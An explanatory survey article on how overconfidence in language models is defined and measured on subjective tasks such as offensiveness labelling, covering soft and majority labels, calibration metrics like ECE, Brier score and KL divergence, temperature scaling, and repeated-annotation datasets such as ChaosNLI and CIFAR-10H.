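# Overconfidence in large language models on subjective tasks

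## What overconfidence means when people disagree about the answer

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Companies and researchers use these models for many tasks, including classifying writing, such as deciding whether a post is offensive or a reply is sarcastic. A model's confidence is the probability it gives its chosen answer, and the model is overconfident when that probability is higher than the evidence supports. The idea is easy to apply to factual questions. If a model puts 95% on each of its answers about capital cities and gets 70% of them right, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

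Reasonable readers disagree about whether a post is offensive or sarcastic, and they can't look up the answer as they could a country's capital. Researchers call such judgments subjective tasks, and defining overconfidence on them takes some care.

Suppose three of five annotators, the people who label the items in a dataset, call a post offensive, and a language model labels it offensive with 99% confidence. If the 99% is the probability that most of the annotators chose "offensive", the model has done well, because most of them did. But if it is the share of people who would call the post offensive, it is about 39 percentage points too high, because the five votes give an estimate of about 60%.

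A similar split occurs in real data. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which five annotators judged each post. For one post, "Why does the mayor look like a Soy version of Justin Trudeau," 60% of them chose the majority label, offensive. Qwen-3, an open-weight language model with no training on the task, called the post normal with 95% confidence, reasoning that "soy" might suggest a youthful appearance. It missed the majority label and left only 5% for a view that 60% of the annotators held. Overconfidence is harder to detect with the invented post, because the model gets the majority label right and ordinary scoring counts its answer as correct.

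### From scores to labels

A classifier is a model that assigns items to a fixed set of classes. It computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two classes, only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0.4 in favour of "offensive" gives that class a probability of 60%, and a gap of 4.6 gives it 99%. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, which is "offensive" in both cases, so a test that only counts correct labels does not distinguish a model that gives 60% from one that gives 99%.

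Training pushes the scores toward a target, which can be a hard label or a soft label. A hard label gives one class probability 1 and every other class probability 0. Dataset builders usually choose that class by vote, which produces the majority label. For the example post, the majority label gives "offensive" probability 1 and "not offensive" probability 0. A soft label spreads the probability over the classes. The natural choice is the annotator distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label. For the example post, that is 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for "not offensive".

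When three of five annotators find a post offensive, a change of mind by one of the three would drop the majority label for "offensive" from 1 to 0, but would move the soft label only from 0.6 to 0.4. The post also gets the same majority label as one that all five annotators found offensive, so without the individual answers there is no way to tell the two posts apart by their labels.

Soft labels can also be made without data on how much annotators disagreed. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), describes label smoothing, which takes a little probability away from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all the classes. Smoothing softens every label by the same amount, however much the annotators disagreed. At the typical setting, the example post gets 0.95 and 0.05, and so does the post on which everybody agreed.

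### Two questions behind one probability

The usual test of confidence is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which eighty of a hundred predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Valdenegro-Toro stresses that calibration can only be seen over a whole dataset, so the 99% on the example post is by itself neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

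The illustration also leaves open what makes a prediction correct. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) show that three published explanations of calibration can each be read in two ways. One explanation is that an event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time. The event might be that the model's answer matches the recorded label, which makes the probability a forecast of the model's own success. Or it might be that a person reading this post picks that label, which makes the probability an estimate of opinion. To check a forecast of success, researchers need many posts with one recorded label each. They can check an estimate of opinion one post at a time, but they need several annotators for each post.

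A model's confidence can be scored against the majority label or against the share of annotators who chose that label. The choice matters little where annotators agree, but a great deal on contested items, where a substantial share of annotators reject the majority label. If annotators split three to two on each of a hundred posts, a model that picks the majority label every time and reports 60% confidence has described the annotators perfectly. Scored against the majority labels, however, it is right every time, so it counts as underconfident by 40 points, while a model that reports 99% on the same answers looks almost flawless. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument in general form. The usual definition of calibration assumes that every item has one right answer, and where that assumption fails, a model has to misrepresent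 human opinion to score well.

Predicting the majority view is still useful, for example to a platform that removes posts by majority rule. But five votes are weak evidence of what most people think. If every possible percentage of people who would call the post offensive was equally plausible beforehand, a three-to-two vote that it is offensive implies only a 66% chance that most people would agree. A model may have better evidence from thousands of similar posts.

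Researchers have not agreed on what a model's output probabilities should represent. Valdenegro-Toro teaches that the probability a model outputs is the likelihood that its prediction is correct. Baan and colleagues (2024) instead recommend that the output probabilities represent how people would label the item, and that a separate component predict when the model is likely to be wrong. They argue that ordinary training fits a single set of probabilities to the labels and gives the model no way to express doubt about that fit. Their position paper supports this recommendation with argument, not experiments. For subjective tasks, the argument seems sound to the extent that the user cares about the people in the minority, because a model that gives the majority label 99% on the example post leaves only 1% to represent the two of five people who disagreed.

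### What more knowledge would remove

Uncertainty about a label is epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more knowledge removes it. It is aleatoric when it comes from the item itself or from differences among its readers, and more training data of the same kind does not reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili may think "kichwa" is as likely to mean head as tail, the same odds as for a coin toss. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, but there is nothing similar to consult about the coin.

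Both kinds of uncertainty apply to the post about the mayor. "Soy" is a political taunt about masculinity, and a model that understands the slang poorly could learn it from more data. Readers would still split three to two even if the model understood it completely. Valdenegro-Toro therefore classifies disagreement among annotators as aleatoric, along with sensor noise.

More information can shift the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two groups of data points that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, a model might predict individual judgments of the example post much better than 60–40 if it had the thread the post appeared in or some facts about who is reading. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the more general point that what is reducible depends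 heavily on what one counts as knowledge. So when researchers call the split on a post irreducible, they mean irreducible for a model that sees only the text and has to answer for readers in general.

A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty produced it. A model may give the example post a 60% chance of being offensive because it has learned how readers divide over such posts, or because it cannot interpret the post and leans slightly toward "offensive". Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote a comparison with weather forecasting, where a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as an uncertain guess from too little data. For the example post, a model should ideally give 60% and have little uncertainty about that figure.

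### Getting a confidence out of a language model

A purpose-built classifier outputs class probabilities directly, but a language model outputs text. Researchers have several ways of getting a confidence score from that model, and these do not always produce the same score.

**Token probabilities.** Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one they use a softmax to assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary. If the prompt asks for a one-word verdict, the probability of the token "offensive" at that position can serve as the model's confidence in that verdict. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions. For answers of several tokens, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long answers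 do not score lower just for being long.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that token probabilities mix variation in wording with uncertainty about the answer, because one meaning can be phrased in many ways. A model judging a post may split its probability between "offensive" and "insulting" without being undecided about the post. The text before an answer also has a large effect on the answer's probability. Kim and Kang measured the probability of the same answers in different contexts, using five open models and four question-answering datasets. The average was 0.15 after the question alone and 0.73 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer.

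Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own answer, then asks how confident it is that the answer is correct, from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). For the example post, the meaning of "correct" is unclear because readers disagree about the answer. The prompt does not mention other readers, so a reply of 99 is no evidence about what the model would output if asked how many people would agree.

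Models also tend to state confidence near the top of the scale. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports that five models of the Qwen2.5 family stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies to factual and mathematical questions. When the models could then either answer or pass, with a penalty for wrong answers, they passed on 27% of the questions with those high scores. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to the strongest systems.

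Researchers can estimate a language model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting the replies, since models normally choose each token with some randomness. If nine out of ten replies are "offensive", the confidence is 90%. All ten replies come from one model, so they are not equivalent to the judgments of ten annotators. If the model answers immediately in a single word, and the sampling doesn't alter its probabilities, the count only approximates the token probability. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 99% will output it about 99 times in a hundred. Sampling adds information when the model reasons before it answers, since different lines of reasoning can lead to different labels.

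Ghosh and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to the agreement among repeated samples and to signals from the models' internal states, with a pooled correlation of 0.09. A report that a model is "99% confident" therefore means little unless readers know which method produced the number.

### Where the concern came from

Researchers were worried about overconfident neural networks before today's language models existed. In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared an early five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on a standard set of images in a hundred classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and other image and document classifiers showed the same pattern. Later work confirmed parts of this, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural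 Networks* (2021) added that the models with the best calibration on familiar data also had the best calibration on unfamiliar data. Guo and colleagues' definition of calibration assumed that each item has one true class.

Other researchers were meanwhile disputing that premise. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued that differences between annotators carry information and that majority voting discards it. A single true label suits a question such as "Is 'learn' a verb?" but often doesn't suit one such as "Is this comment toxic?". Plank proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. The term excludes mistakes, such as those caused by inattention. The idea was not new in 2022, since Poesio and Artstein had written about annotator disagreement in 2005, and Aroyo and Welty about a range of reasonable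 interpretations in 2015.

Both papers are now more useful as history than as evidence about current systems, but researchers have since combined their concerns. Lu and colleagues start from the claim that majority labels themselves often make language models overconfident on posts that readers disagree about. Plank had also noticed that most papers at the time that proposed new ways to learn from varied labels still graded the resulting models against hard labels.

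## How overconfidence is measured, and how the measures can mislead

The same model can appear almost perfectly calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on which labels researchers score it against. An invented test set shows how much the two results can differ. It has equal numbers of four kinds of post, on which 100%, 90%, 60% and 60% of annotators choose the majority label. Two models label the posts, and both always pick the majority label. Model H was trained on hard labels and gives every answer a confidence of 0.98. Model S was trained on soft labels and gives the share of annotators who chose the label as its confidence, so its confidences are 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

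### Expected calibration error

Calibration shows only across many predictions, so the most common measure of it sorts them into groups. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers place a model's predictions in bins by confidence, for instance fifteen bins of equal width. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

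The sum runs over the bins. N is the total number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the proportion of predictions in bin m that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence.

Defining a "right" answer is a separate choice. Voted-label ECE counts an answer as right when it matches the majority label. Models H and S always match it, so their accuracy is 1 in every bin. H's confidence is 0.02 below its accuracy in every bin, so its ECE is 0.02. S's confidence is below its accuracy by 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which averages to an ECE of 0.225. By this measure, H's calibration is excellent and S is badly underconfident.

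True-label ECE counts an answer as right when it matches a label drawn at random from the annotators' labels. In a large sample, S is right on 60% of the posts where its confidence is 0.6 and on 90% of those where it is 0.9, so its ECE is 0. H is right on 77.5% of the posts, the average of the four shares, but its confidence is 0.98, so its ECE is 0.205.

Both figures for H are correct. Its confidence is close to how often it matches the vote, but about 20 percentage points above the average chance that another person would agree.

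The two measures differ because of voting. If a dataset has only one annotator per post, chosen at random, the recorded label is already a random draw, so ordinary ECE estimates true-label ECE.

ECE has other weaknesses that don't depend on people disagreeing. Its value depends on where the bins begin and end. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can get an ECE near zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every item. Suppose a model A always picks the majority label and gives a confidence of 0.775. Its true-label ECE is 0, the same as for S, although its confidence is the same for a unanimous post as for one that splits readers three to two.

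Errors can also cancel inside a bin. H is 0.02 too low on the unanimous posts and 0.08 or 0.38 too high on the others. All its predictions fall in one bin, so the shortfall offsets part of the excess. ECE in its usual form also covers only the probability of the chosen answer, so *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) rejects it for tasks with varied labels.

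### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets its best expected score by giving the actual probability that its answer is right. Model A therefore no longer ties with model S. With labels drawn at random from the annotators, S scores 0.143, A 0.174 and H 0.216, where lower is better.

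This property doesn't help when the labels come from a vote. The probability that the answer matches the majority label is 1 on every post in the example, so the ideal confidence is also 1. Against the majority labels, H gets an almost perfect score of 0.0004 and S gets 0.083.

Even with random draws, S can't reach 0, because no model can predict which annotator will be drawn. Researchers can remove this randomness by replacing yᵢ with the annotators' share. S then scores 0, A 0.032 and H 0.074.

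A single Brier score does not indicate why a model did badly. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, separates the causes by extending an old decomposition of the score to annotator shares:

Brier = miscalibration − resolution + spread

Spread is how much the shares vary from item to item, and it is the same for every model. Resolution is the part of that variation that the model's confidence levels separate. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and share within the bins. In the example, the spread is 0.032. S separates all of it, so its score is 0. A separates none of it, so its score stays at 0.032. H also separates none of it, and its miscalibration adds 0.042, which brings its score to 0.074.

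### Distances from the annotator distribution

When a task has three or more labels, a model may give its chosen answer exactly the right probability and still divide the remainder wrongly. KL divergence covers the whole distribution. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, give it as:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

For one item, pₖ is the share of annotators who chose class k and qₖ is the model's probability for that class. Researchers average the KL divergence over all items. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to a label that some people chose. On a post with a 60–40 split, H's confidence of 0.98 produces a divergence of 0.90. Raising the confidence by about two percentage points, to 0.9999, would more than triple the divergence to 3.01. A few extreme predictions can therefore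 dominate the average. KL divergence is also never negative, so it cannot by itself distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

The order of p and q matters because swapping them weights the errors by the model's probabilities instead of the annotators' shares. Both versions reach 0 only when the distributions match, so Singh and colleagues are mistaken when they object that a model would minimise the swapped version by putting everything on one class. Their preferred order still has the advantage of giving the most weight to the labels that people chose.

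Cross-entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ, is the usual training loss for classifiers. It equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the annotators' labels, which measures how spread out the labels are. Because this entropy varies between items, their scores are hard to compare. A perfect prediction on a post where annotators split 60–40 has a cross-entropy of 0.67, while a poor prediction that gives 60% to the label every annotator chose has a lower, and therefore seemingly better, cross-entropy of 0.51.

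LeWiDi, a series of competitions on learning from annotator disagreement, used cross-entropy in its earlier editions. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report that the organisers dropped it for the third edition because an earlier study had found that it behaves counterintuitively. For unordered labels they replaced it with a version of the mean absolute distance. With two labels, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, write the measure as:

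Mean absolute distance = (1/N) Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose "offensive" for post i, and qᵢ is the model's probability for "offensive". H has a distance of 0.215, slightly more than its true-label ECE, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. With more than two labels, researchers sum the differences over all labels. Some then halve the sum to get the total variation distance, so published figures for the same predictions can differ by a factor of two.

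Mean absolute distance ignores the order of the labels. If everyone rates a reply 1 on a six-point sarcasm scale, a model that puts all its probability on 2 gets the same score as one that puts it all on 6. For such scales the LeWiDi organisers use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the misplaced probability by the number of steps it would have to move to be correct. This distance is 1 for the first model and 5 for the second.

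A model that has learned very little can also score well on distance measures. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated premises, notes that a model that always gives about 0.5 will score well on contested items, because the annotators' shares are also near 0.5. A small average distance on contested posts is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell which posts are contested.

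### Correlations with human disagreement

Correlations test that ability more directly. Plank traces entropy correlation to a 2020 paper by Uma and colleagues. The entropy of a distribution is

entropy(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

which is 0 when everyone chooses the same label, 0.33 for a 90–10 split and 0.67 for a 60–40 split. Researchers compute it for the annotators and for the model on each item, then take the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

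r = cov(entropy(pᵢ), entropy(qᵢ)) / (sd(entropy(pᵢ)) × sd(entropy(qᵢ)))

The numerator is the covariance, which is positive if the model tends to spread its probabilities more on items where people's labels are more spread out. Dividing by the two standard deviations puts the result between −1 and 1.

For tasks with two labels, Ni and colleagues use variance correlation, which has the same form but uses variance instead of entropy. An item's variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for the annotators and qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) for the model. The annotators' variance is 0 when they all agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly.

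Neither correlation depends on which label the model favors. As Ni and colleagues note, if 20% of annotators call a post offensive and the model gives "offensive" a probability of 80%, the two variances are identical, even though the model favors the label most annotators did not choose.

Correlations also don't measure how high a model's confidence is. A model that gave 0.999, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 on the four kinds of post would have an entropy correlation above 0.99, even though its confidence never drops below 98%. That ordering would help a platform decide which posts to send to a human moderator first, but it would not help someone who takes the probabilities at face value.

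The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), common in tests on factual questions, can also miss overconfidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so adding the same amount to every confidence score leaves it unchanged.

The table below gives the scores of the three invented models. The Brier scores count only the probability of the chosen label.

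| Measure | H: always 0.98 | A: always 0.775 | S: annotators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted-label ECE | 0.02 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| True-label ECE | 0.205 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score, majority labels | 0.0004 | 0.051 | 0.083 |
| Brier score, annotators' shares | 0.074 | 0.032 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 0.478 | 0.115 | 0 |
| Mean absolute distance | 0.215 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Entropy and variance correlation | undefined | undefined | 1 |

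The correlations are undefined for H and A because their confidence never varies.

A similar contrast appears in the study of unstated premises, where five annotators judged each political tweet. One classifier learned to predict the share of votes, and another the vote counts. Against majority labels they scored almost the same, at 0.671 and 0.675 on a version of the F1 score that weights both classes equally. But the vote-count model was much better at ranking tweets by disagreement, with a correlation of 0.282 against 0.172, and its calibration error relative to the votes was lower, at 0.017 against 0.114. The test set had only 148 tweets, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

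Every measure that uses annotator shares depends on how accurately those shares are known. If 60% of readers would call a post offensive, the share among five randomly chosen annotators will differ from that figure by 17 percentage points on average, so a model that gave exactly 60% would seem to be wrong by that much. The shares also don't show why people disagreed, so a model can get a perfect score by matching a 60–40 split that came partly from careless annotators.

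### The dispute over calibration error

Baan and colleagues proposed in 2022 that any calibration measure should rate a model as perfectly calibrated if it outputs the annotator distribution. They tested ECE against this requirement on part of ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An "oracle" that output the share of annotators who chose each label had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority labels. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained on single labels for the same task, had an ECE of 0.14, so it appeared better calibrated than the annotators' own distribution. ChaosNLI was built from pairs with weak majorities, which makes the oracle's penalty larger than it would be on typical data, but any disagreement produces some penalty.

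Baan and colleagues recommended comparing the model with the annotators one item at a time. They proposed three comparisons: the difference in entropy, whether the model ranks the classes in the same order as the annotators, and the total variation distance, which they considered the strictest. An oracle that predicts the annotators' label distribution exactly gets a perfect score on all three.

They then used the new measures to test temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a trained model's scores by one number. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, the model made fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched the annotators almost exactly. On average, its predictions went from having too little entropy to having too much. The researchers chose the temperature on the test data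 to show the method at its best, so a realistic application would probably do no better.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) accept the objection to majority labels but keep ECE. They draw a label for every item from its annotator distribution, compute the ECE, and average the results over 100 repetitions. In their view, this true-label ECE reflects the overconfidence a user would experience if one person's judgment decided whether the model was right. They add the Brier score and cross-entropy to cover the rest of the distribution.

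This resolves the objection about the oracle, whose true-label ECE would be 0 in a large enough sample. The case for looking at individual items still stands, because model A also gets 0.

Drawing labels also adds some noise. Chance differences between confidence and accuracy in a bin count as error in either direction, so averaging over 100 draws doesn't remove them. By a rough calculation, even the oracle would have a calibration error of 2 to 3% on a test set of about 1,560 items, the size of the one Tao and colleagues took from ChaosNLI. Kohli and the study of unstated premises avoid this by comparing each bin's average confidence directly with its average annotator share.

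Voted-label ECE still suits a platform that removes posts by majority vote, but it is misleading as evidence that the model's probabilities reflect how people judge the posts. Kohli found that it can even reverse the ranking of models.

Researchers who study disagreement now commonly report several measures. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), for example, reports accuracy against the majority label, total variation distance, and a correlation between human and model uncertainty. Mainstream evaluations rarely address calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

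### Why majority labels give too low a temperature

The choice of label also matters when researchers try to correct overconfidence. In temperature scaling, the probability of class k becomes

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zₖ is the model's raw score for the class and T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities flatter and one below 1 makes them sharper. The order of the classes never changes, so the model's answers stay the same. With two classes and a gap of 4.6 between the scores, the confidence is 99% at T = 1, 91% at T = 2 and 60% at T = 11.5.

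Researchers choose the temperature, T, using items the model was not trained on. They normally pick the value that minimises the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. If that label comes from a vote, contested items push T in the wrong direction.

Suppose annotators split 60–40 on a post, and a model predicts the majority label with a confidence of 0.9. Measured against the majority label, the loss is 0.11, and lowering the confidence to 0.6 would raise it to 0.51. Measured against the annotator distribution, the loss is 0.98 at a confidence of 0.9 and falls to 0.67, its lowest possible value, at 0.6. For this post, a lower temperature would therefore reduce the loss against the majority label, while a higher one would reduce the loss against the annotator distribution.

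Tao and colleagues prove that the best temperature for majority labels is lower than the best temperature for soft labels. Their proof assumes a group of contested items on which the vote always yields the true majority label and the model already gives that label more probability than annotators do. If the model were underconfident on those items, lowering the temperature would improve the fit to both kinds of label, and the proof would not hold.

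The result concerns only which of the two temperatures is higher, and both can be above 1. For one image classifier, the temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with soft labels.

When the labels come from a vote, the items where the model's answer differs from the recorded label keep the temperature from falling to zero, because a confident wrong answer has a very high loss. The proof's explanation, that the items on which annotators agree have this effect, is imprecise, because items that the model gets right always favour a lower temperature, whether or not people agree about them. The better a model predicts the majority, the fewer errors there are to limit its confidence.

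Tao and colleagues define the error on a single item as the gap between the model's confidence and the share of annotators who chose the same answer. In their second proposition, they show that after scaling on majority labels, the expected gap does not shrink, and normally grows, as annotators' entropy rises. They assume that the model's confidence is roughly independent of how much people disagree, and that the majority share falls as entropy rises.

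The conclusion follows almost directly from those assumptions, because if confidence stays at 0.95 while the majority share drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the gap between them has to widen. The assumption about confidence is doubtful because it rules out a model that is less confident on contested posts. An appendix to the paper argues that the result would hold even more strongly for such a model, but lower confidence on those posts would narrow the gap.

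The proposition is therefore best read as describing models that have not learned where people disagree. The measurements fit it fairly well. For two image classifiers, the gap rose from about 2% on nearly unanimous images to about 18% on the most contested ones. For a language model on ChaosNLI, the gap was high at every level of disagreement, between 19% and 25%.

### What happened on invented and real data

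Tao and colleagues first built a small dataset of three clusters of points on a plane, for which they knew the right answer. The labels in two clusters were certain, while those in the middle cluster were split 70% to 30% between two classes. They trained a small neural network on the majority labels, so every point in the middle cluster was labeled as the 70% class.

Temperature scaling on majority labels then gave T = 0.62, which made the network more confident. ECE measured against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, so the correction would have looked successful on the usual check. ECE measured against the true labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, and the remaining error was concentrated in the middle cluster. Two other standard corrections, which adjust confidence differently but used the same majority labels, gave true-label ECEs of 9.65% and 9.70%.

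On real data, ordinary temperature scaling on majority labels lowered RoBERTa's true-label ECE on ChaosNLI from 27.8% to 10.6%. When Tao and colleagues instead fitted the temperature to one randomly drawn annotation per item, the ECE fell to 2.8%, which is about the lowest value possible given the noise in the measure. The table shows the same comparison for other models, with true-label ECE in percent.

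| Dataset and model | No scaling | Scaling on majority labels | Scaling on one random annotation per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | 27.8 | 10.6 | 2.8 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa | 36.0 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10H (everyday images), ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions), EfficientNet-B4 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 10.1 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions), ResNet-18 | 34.6 | 22.3 | 5.1 |

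Scaling on majority labels reduced true-label ECE in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Tao and colleagues tried, five of which are in the table. The result was different on the invented data because the network there was underconfident relative to the majority labels, so the correction sharpened its probabilities. The real models were overconfident even relative to those labels, so any sensible correction would have flattened their probabilities.

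The harm is therefore most likely for models that already represent disagreement well. Because Model S always picks the majority label, scaling on majority labels would push its temperature toward zero and its confidence toward 1 on every post, in effect turning it into Model H.

The results for skin lesions are weaker evidence because the annotations were synthetic. ISIC 2019 has no public readings of each image by several doctors, so Tao and colleagues simulated nine dermatologists per image. For DermaMNIST they simulated five. For ISIC 2019 they used a table of how often doctors confuse one diagnosis with another. If an image's agreed diagnosis was melanoma, for instance, each simulated doctor had a 73% chance of giving it that label and a 14% chance of calling it a mole, however clear the picture was. These experiments show how the corrections perform if disagreement follows that pattern,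 but they don't establish how overconfident the classifiers would be relative to real dermatologists.

Tao and colleagues also found that a more flexible correction could not make up for the wrong labels. A method that adjusts the scores of all classes together left RoBERTa with a true-label ECE of 11.6% when it used majority labels, slightly worse than the single temperature. With the annotator distributions, the same method reached 2.6%. Only the labels differed between the two runs, so this is the clearest evidence that they caused the poor calibration.

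One annotation per item works as well as a hundred because the procedure has only one number to estimate, and the average loss over many random labels is close to the loss against the full distributions. This holds even though a single label gives almost no information about how divided people are on that item. The annotation has to come from a randomly chosen person, since a label that a committee has already agreed on would bring back the original problem.

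Even a correction that used no annotator data did well on ChaosNLI. It applied label smoothing to the majority labels, with the amount set by the model's average uncertainty, and reduced RoBERTa's error to 4.2%. On one of the skin-lesion classifiers, it only lowered the error from 17.0% to 15.5%, because the model's uncertainty did not predict the simulated disagreement well.

Such crude information is enough, which suggests that most of the improvement in ECE came from setting the overall level of confidence correctly. Cross-entropy against the share of annotators who chose each label supports this reading. For RoBERTa, it fell from 1.384 to 0.886 with ordinary scaling, which uses majority labels, and to 0.862 with one random annotation per item, so ordinary scaling achieved 95% of the improvement. The gap between the two versions is large in ECE, 10.6% against 2.8%, but small in cross-entropy,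 which covers each item's whole distribution. Scaling applies the same temperature to every post. It can correct a model that is too confident on average, but two posts with the same scores will still get the same confidence, even if readers agree about one and are split over the other.

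## Repeated-annotation studies: what disagreement consists of

Comparing a model's confidence with the distribution of annotators' labels makes sense only if their disagreement reflects more than mistakes. Suppose two of five annotators call a post harmless because they read it differently from the other three. A model that assigns 99% to "offensive" has then missed a real division of opinion. But if those two misunderstood the instructions, 99% may be about right. A handful of labels per item can't show which happened, so researchers have collected labels from much larger panels, and some have also asked annotators to explain their choices or describe their backgrounds.

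### Datasets with many labels per item

ChaosNLI covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build it, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, took 3,113 sentence pairs from two older datasets and collected 100 new labels for each. They chose pairs on which the five original annotators had split three to two. To keep careless workers out, they tested applicants on easy pairs with known answers, and about 40% failed.

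In one pair, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached. The second is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Of the 100 annotators, 50 answered that the second sentence follows from the first, and 50 that it neither follows from nor contradicts it. The pair's label in the older dataset is "follows", decided by a three-to-two vote.

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had people sort 10,000 photographs into ten categories such as cat, dog and ship. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. The images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, which suited the researchers because people rarely disagree about sharp pictures.

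Two other datasets cover judgments that depend more on values. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. DICES-990 has 990 conversations with about 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. In DICES-350, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations.

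POPQUORN (Pei and Jurgens, 2023, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*) has smaller panels but more information about its annotators. Its 1,484 annotators matched the US population in sex, age and race. On average, each email has 6.7 politeness ratings and each Reddit comment has 8.7 offensiveness ratings.

Large panels give fairly stable results. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people label 200 of the pairs from each older dataset. The KL divergence between the two groups' distributions averaged about 0.04, and a rough calculation suggests chance alone would produce about 0.02. The language models they tested were more than ten times as far from the first group as the second group was. Even so, the two groups chose different majority labels on 6% of the sampled pairs from one older dataset and 14% from the other.

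Nie and colleagues take the splits as evidence of different but plausible interpretations, but the stability of the splits alone doesn't establish that. If a tenth of all annotators clicked at random, or a confusing sentence misled the same share of readers each time, a second panel would make those mistakes at about the same rate.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Annotators may disagree because the text is ambiguous, because their values or backgrounds differ, because the guidelines don't fully specify the standard, or because somebody made a mistake. A single disagreement can have several of these causes. The instructions for ChaosNLI defined "follows" as "definitely correct". Readers of the parachute pair may disagree about whether gliding is a kind of falling, because the text is ambiguous. They may also disagree about how much doubt "definitely" allows, because the guidelines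 don't specify it.

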